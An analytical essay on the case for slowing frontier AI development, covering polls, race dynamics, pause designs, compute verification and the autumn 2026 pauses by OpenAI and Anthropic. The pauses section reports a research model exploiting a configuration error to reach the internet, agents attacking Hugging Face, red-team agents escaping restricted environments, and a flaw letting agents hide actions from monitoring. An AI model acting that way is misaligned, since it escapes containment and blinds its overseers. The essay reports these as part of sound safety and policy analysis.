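Very few Americans want AI to move faster. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 people, reports that only 2% of adults thought it was advancing too slowly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adult citizens about regulation. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on an Economist/YouGov poll, and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump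 the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports on an Axios Harris poll. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also published a survey.

| Poll | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
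| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | The pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Getting AI right even if progress is slower, or advancing rapidly even if that risks mistakes | 77% getting it right, 23% advancing rapidly |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 65% too little |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | Nearly three-quarters in support |

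The Axios Harris wording favours caution because it pairs slowness with getting things right and speed with mistakes. Pew's question is more neutral, but its result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that the public is demanding acceleration.

None of these questions mentions forgone cures, so the answers don't show how people would weigh cures against a risk of extinction. People can also think AI is moving too fast without fearing extinction. In a poll by YouGov (2026), only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, while 65% agreed that AI will open up ways of doing things that we can't yet imagine. Jobs are a more common worry. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs. Americans were divided on whether it will do more harm or good in health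 care, where supporters of speed promise the most.

Bostrom's analysis implies that young people should prefer a later launch than old people should. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become more negative after improving for two years, and that the change was greatest among young adults. This fits his prediction but supports it only weakly, because young people may have other reasons for their views. Poll results differ even on whether young people worry more about work. Quinnipiac found that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs, while a CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses.

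These polls also cover only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. Pollsters could test this better by asking people in many countries whether they would accept a stated risk of extinction to end most diseases ten years sooner. By varying the risk and the number of years, they could estimate how much risk the public would accept for each year gained, and whether that differs for parents, old people and people who are seriously ill.

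### Who decides now?

A few company leaders make most of the decisions about when to build and release stronger systems. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in 1945, as a precedent. Three physicists had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead without the consent of anyone else it might have killed.

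Today's decision-makers also have money at stake. Suppose a founder owns $10 billion of shares in an AI company, and a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If she valued her own life at $1 billion, the extra safety would be worth $10 million to her. If the delay also reduced the value of her shares by 1%, it would cost her $100 million. She would choose not to delay, even though she too would die if the launch failed. Nearly everyone else would face the same extra risk without owning any shares.

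Even so, a company leader may favour a slower pace. Amodei called for one in September 2026, although his company was growing quickly. A slowdown that applied to every company would harm a leading company less than slowing down alone, and might even protect its position. So neither a call for speed nor a call for restraint shows that leaders have set aside their financial interests.

Money may not be the main problem. In *Full speed ahead!*, written before Amodei changed his position, Häggström guesses that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than profit does. If that is true of people in his role, making them sell their shares would not remove their interest in being first.

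## Could development be slowed without making matters worse?

Even someone who thinks a year of safety research is worth a year of lost cures can oppose a pause. If only careful developers stop, careless ones may build AGI first, without the extra safety work. How likely that is depends on how far behind the careless developers are, who takes part in the pause and whether anyone can check that participants have stopped.

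### If only the careful developers stop

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build more capable AI. If one stops, the others carry on, and AGI arrives almost as soon as it would have. The developer that stopped loses income and any influence it had over how the others behave. Amodei warns that refusing to build AI could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

The strength of this argument depends on how much more dangerous the rival is. Suppose the leading developer would cause a catastrophe with probability p if it launched now and p′ if it paused first, while a rival that overtook it would cause one with probability R. The pause lowers the total risk as long as the chance of being overtaken is below

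(p − p′) / (R − p′).

If p is 10%, p′ is 7% and R is 20%, the limit is 23%. If R is 40%, the limit falls to 9%. But if R is 10%, the same as p, the limit is 100%, so the pause can't raise the risk, however likely the rival is to win. The race argument therefore needs evidence that the rival is considerably more careless than the leader. Some people would still fear the rival's victory for other reasons, such as what a dictatorship might do with an AI that obeyed it.

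This argument and the case from forgone cures also can't both apply at full strength. If one developer paused and rivals built AGI almost as soon, the cures would arrive almost as soon too, and few lives would be lost to the delay. A pause that delayed the cures by years must have slowed the rivals as well.

Supporters of a slowdown reply that the race itself makes AI more dangerous. Suppose two evenly matched companies could each cut the risk from 20% to 10% with six more months of safety work. If only one waits, the other wins and the risk stays at 20%. If both wait, each has the same even chance of winning as if both had rushed, but the risk falls to 10%. In a case like this, the race argument is a reason to seek an agreement rather than to go faster.

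Amodei hopes that competition can also improve safety, since companies may copy a rival's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He concedes in his November essay that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this influence on safety doesn't justify speeding up the field, because even Anthropic's safety practices are far from good enough and a company could set an example from second place.

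### How long is the lead?

Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's most advanced work stopped. Catching up would presumably take longer than the current lead because the rival moves more slowly. At two-thirds of the leader's speed, for example, it would need 12 months to make the progress the leader made in eight.

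Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports similar figures from Amodei, who thinks the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than six months to a year ahead of Chinese models. If one American company stopped alone, another would therefore pass it within a few months. A law that held them all back could last until Chinese developers caught up. This is a strong argument for a law over voluntary restraint, since a law gains several months without letting China take the lead.

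Those months fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. He would extend the lead by limiting China's access to chips and stopping the theft of models. The Indian Express reports that he also wants measures against unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If these measures failed, a longer slowdown would need China's agreement.

Delays also add up, because a rival could overtake at any stage of development, as Gan points out. A country with an eight-month lead that pauses for six months has two months left for later stages. The version of Gan's safety programme that begins with 7.5 months of safety work would use up nearly all of an eight-month lead, but less than two-thirds of the year that the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up.

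All these estimates assume that the rival continues as before. A successful theft could close the gap immediately. But a rival that has been following the leader would have to find the next steps itself once the leader stopped, which is usually harder. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and particularly doubts that China would push far beyond the present frontier.

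### Who does the pausing?

Bostrom considers three kinds of pause. In the first, the leading company uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. He finds this fairly attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become a permanent ban. If the danger is very clear by then, the competitor might agree to stop too. But the pause can't outlast the lead, which he puts at a few months, and it isn't clear who is ahead.

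A national moratorium could last longer, but it could also drive work abroad or into secret projects. Governments would probably exempt national security, in which case development might move from companies to the armed forces. Bostrom expects this shift to bring more attention to destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. It might also make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize power. A shift to the military seems quite likely, because a government that fears a foreign rival is especially reluctant to restrain its own armed forces.

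Bostrom thinks officials who impose a moratorium for practical reasons are more likely to end it than politicians swept up in a mass movement against AI. A government could instead allow any system that met a safety standard. He considers this better in theory but doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough.

An international ban could close the military loophole if it covered every new frontier system. But stopping the work everywhere would make the ban more likely to become permanent. Enforcing it might also require enough surveillance and control to push the world towards dictatorship. If enforcement were weak, development would continue in secret or in the countries least willing to cooperate.

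Bostrom suggests that a temporary ban might never end because, each time the launch date arrived, people could prefer to wait a little longer. He compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Setting a fixed end date, so that extending the ban required a new decision, would make endless delay less likely, but it might also end the pause before the system was safe.

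Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could do harm. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may take the next warning less seriously. AI companies might band together to play down the risks, and talk of how powerful AI will be could persuade more governments to race to build it. Bostrom calls these outcomes plausible but gives no probabilities, and he acknowledges that such a campaign could also bring more money for safety research. A similar list would be easy to write for not pausing, so the length of this one is little evidence of which choice is safer, and the list is most useful for designing a pause.

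One design he mentions avoids several of the failures. If American and Chinese developers were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, the two countries could pause large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle.

### Precedents and inspectors

Supporters of slowing AI often point out that people have held back powerful technologies before. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain gene-splicing experiments, and most of that work resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in California the next year. But the pause affected a small scientific community with little money at stake, and nobody feared that a year's delay could lose them a war.

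Arms control is a closer comparison. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles did include inspections, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Rivals can therefore keep an agreement that limits them both, at least when each can count what the other has.

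For AI, the easiest thing to count is computing power, since training a leading model takes a great many specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Gan cites research which finds that outsiders can detect and monitor large amounts of computing power, and can distinguish training a model from running it for customers. Some rules would be much harder to check than others. The AI Futures Project lists four ways to slow a leading company, and Gan sets out what inspectors would have to observe for each:

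| Rule | The AI Futures Project's example | What inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on improving models | All computing power serves customers | That no chips are training or improving models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its computing, and whether it publishes the research |
| Delay before using new models for AI research | Nine months | Which model the researchers are using |
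| Limit on danger | 1% existential risk per company per month | The danger itself, as judged by outside assessors |

A pause that leaves data centres idle is the easiest to verify, but nobody can use those data centres for safety research, which is the main reason to pause. A pause that lets safety research continue is more useful but harder to police, because inspectors would have to distinguish that research from research that also makes models more capable.

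Monitoring large clusters would also become less effective with time. If better algorithms kept halving the computation needed for training every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,600 four years from now. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since research on them needs chips too. But inspectors would still have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, so monitoring suits a pause of a year or two better than a permanent ban.

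### Amodei's three steps

"Pacing the Frontier" was the title of an open letter in July 2026. Amodei used the phrase in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

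First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would test finished models, check training methods and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei says governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

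Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. This is some evidence that companies copy one another's safety practices, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up months of its lead. Companies have also fallen short of the promise, according to Mowshowitz, who writes that they have let evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

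Musk's support was narrower. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it wouldn't stop a company from using its strongest model to build the next one, which is the feedback loop that worries Amodei most.

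### The pauses of autumn 2026

In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked during training. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the halt lasted 11 days, which would mean that it began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September.

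OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

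The halt shows that a company can stop training its best models, repair a specific fault and start again without the pause becoming a lasting ban. But it lasted only 11 days, less than a tenth of even a four-month lead, which is too short to show whether a rival would overtake a company that stopped for longer. OpenAI could also resume once it had found and fixed the fault, whereas a pause to work out whether a model has hidden aims would have no such obvious end.

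Anthropic's delay was longer, and no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, planned to add more than 100, and had found and corrected over 18,000 internal security problems. The article describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

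| Measure | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model gained limited internet access | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | To improve security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic holds back general release of new frontier models | To get better at detecting misuse | No fixed end |
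| Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | To keep people involved in AI development | 14 days for each model, with safety work exempt |

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese models, or an eighth of a 12-month one. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's share price is weak evidence of what a much longer delay would do.

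Both companies kept releasing frontier models after September, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), an article on a Bulgarian news site. It reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google's releases fit the race argument, but they are weak evidence for it because the measures were too small to give Google much reason to respond.

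The 14-day wait has drawn the harshest criticism. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h when the only safe option is to stop.

A rough calculation supports part of his complaint. Suppose each new model would double the speed of research. During the two-week wait, the company could still use its previous model and get half as much done, so it would lose only seven days. Over the six generations of Claude in Häggström's example, the loss would be six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which by the same reasoning would delay research by six to nine months. That could slow development significantly, but it would also use up most or all of the lead over China.

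### What governments did

Amodei's second essay is mainly a proposal for that law. Leading companies would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, and again before they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. The law would also require embedded evaluators and the waiting period. Regulators could stop the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. As Diario TI notes, Amodei gives no figures for those levels, so he hasn't yet solved Bostrom's problem of writing a precise enough standard.

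Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the plan depends too heavily on the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he says that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that large companies would write the rules to keep others out. The proposal partly addresses this by exempting smaller companies, but a small company that caught up with the leaders would face the same rules.

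Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, that companies could satisfy the law without becoming safer. He points out that Anthropic already has two safety frameworks, one it wrote to comply with a California law and one it wrote for itself. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to pausing itself or only to pausing while China continues.

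Some politicians want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. President Trump, by contrast, refused a slowdown in September. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

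His administration has preferred voluntary measures. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. But a company could abandon the accord without breaking any law, so it does little to reassure a developer who fears that rivals will cheat.

Trump was more willing to talk to China about accidents. At their September meeting, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was due to meet by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is described in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott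 Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping people in control.

None of these measures limits what either country may build. An incident channel could still stop one side from mistaking an accident with AI for an attack, and shared tests could help the two governments agree on what counts as dangerous. But such talks can't show whether either side would accept inspections. The governments could test this on a small scale by each letting the other's inspectors confirm that one large data centre had stood idle for a week.
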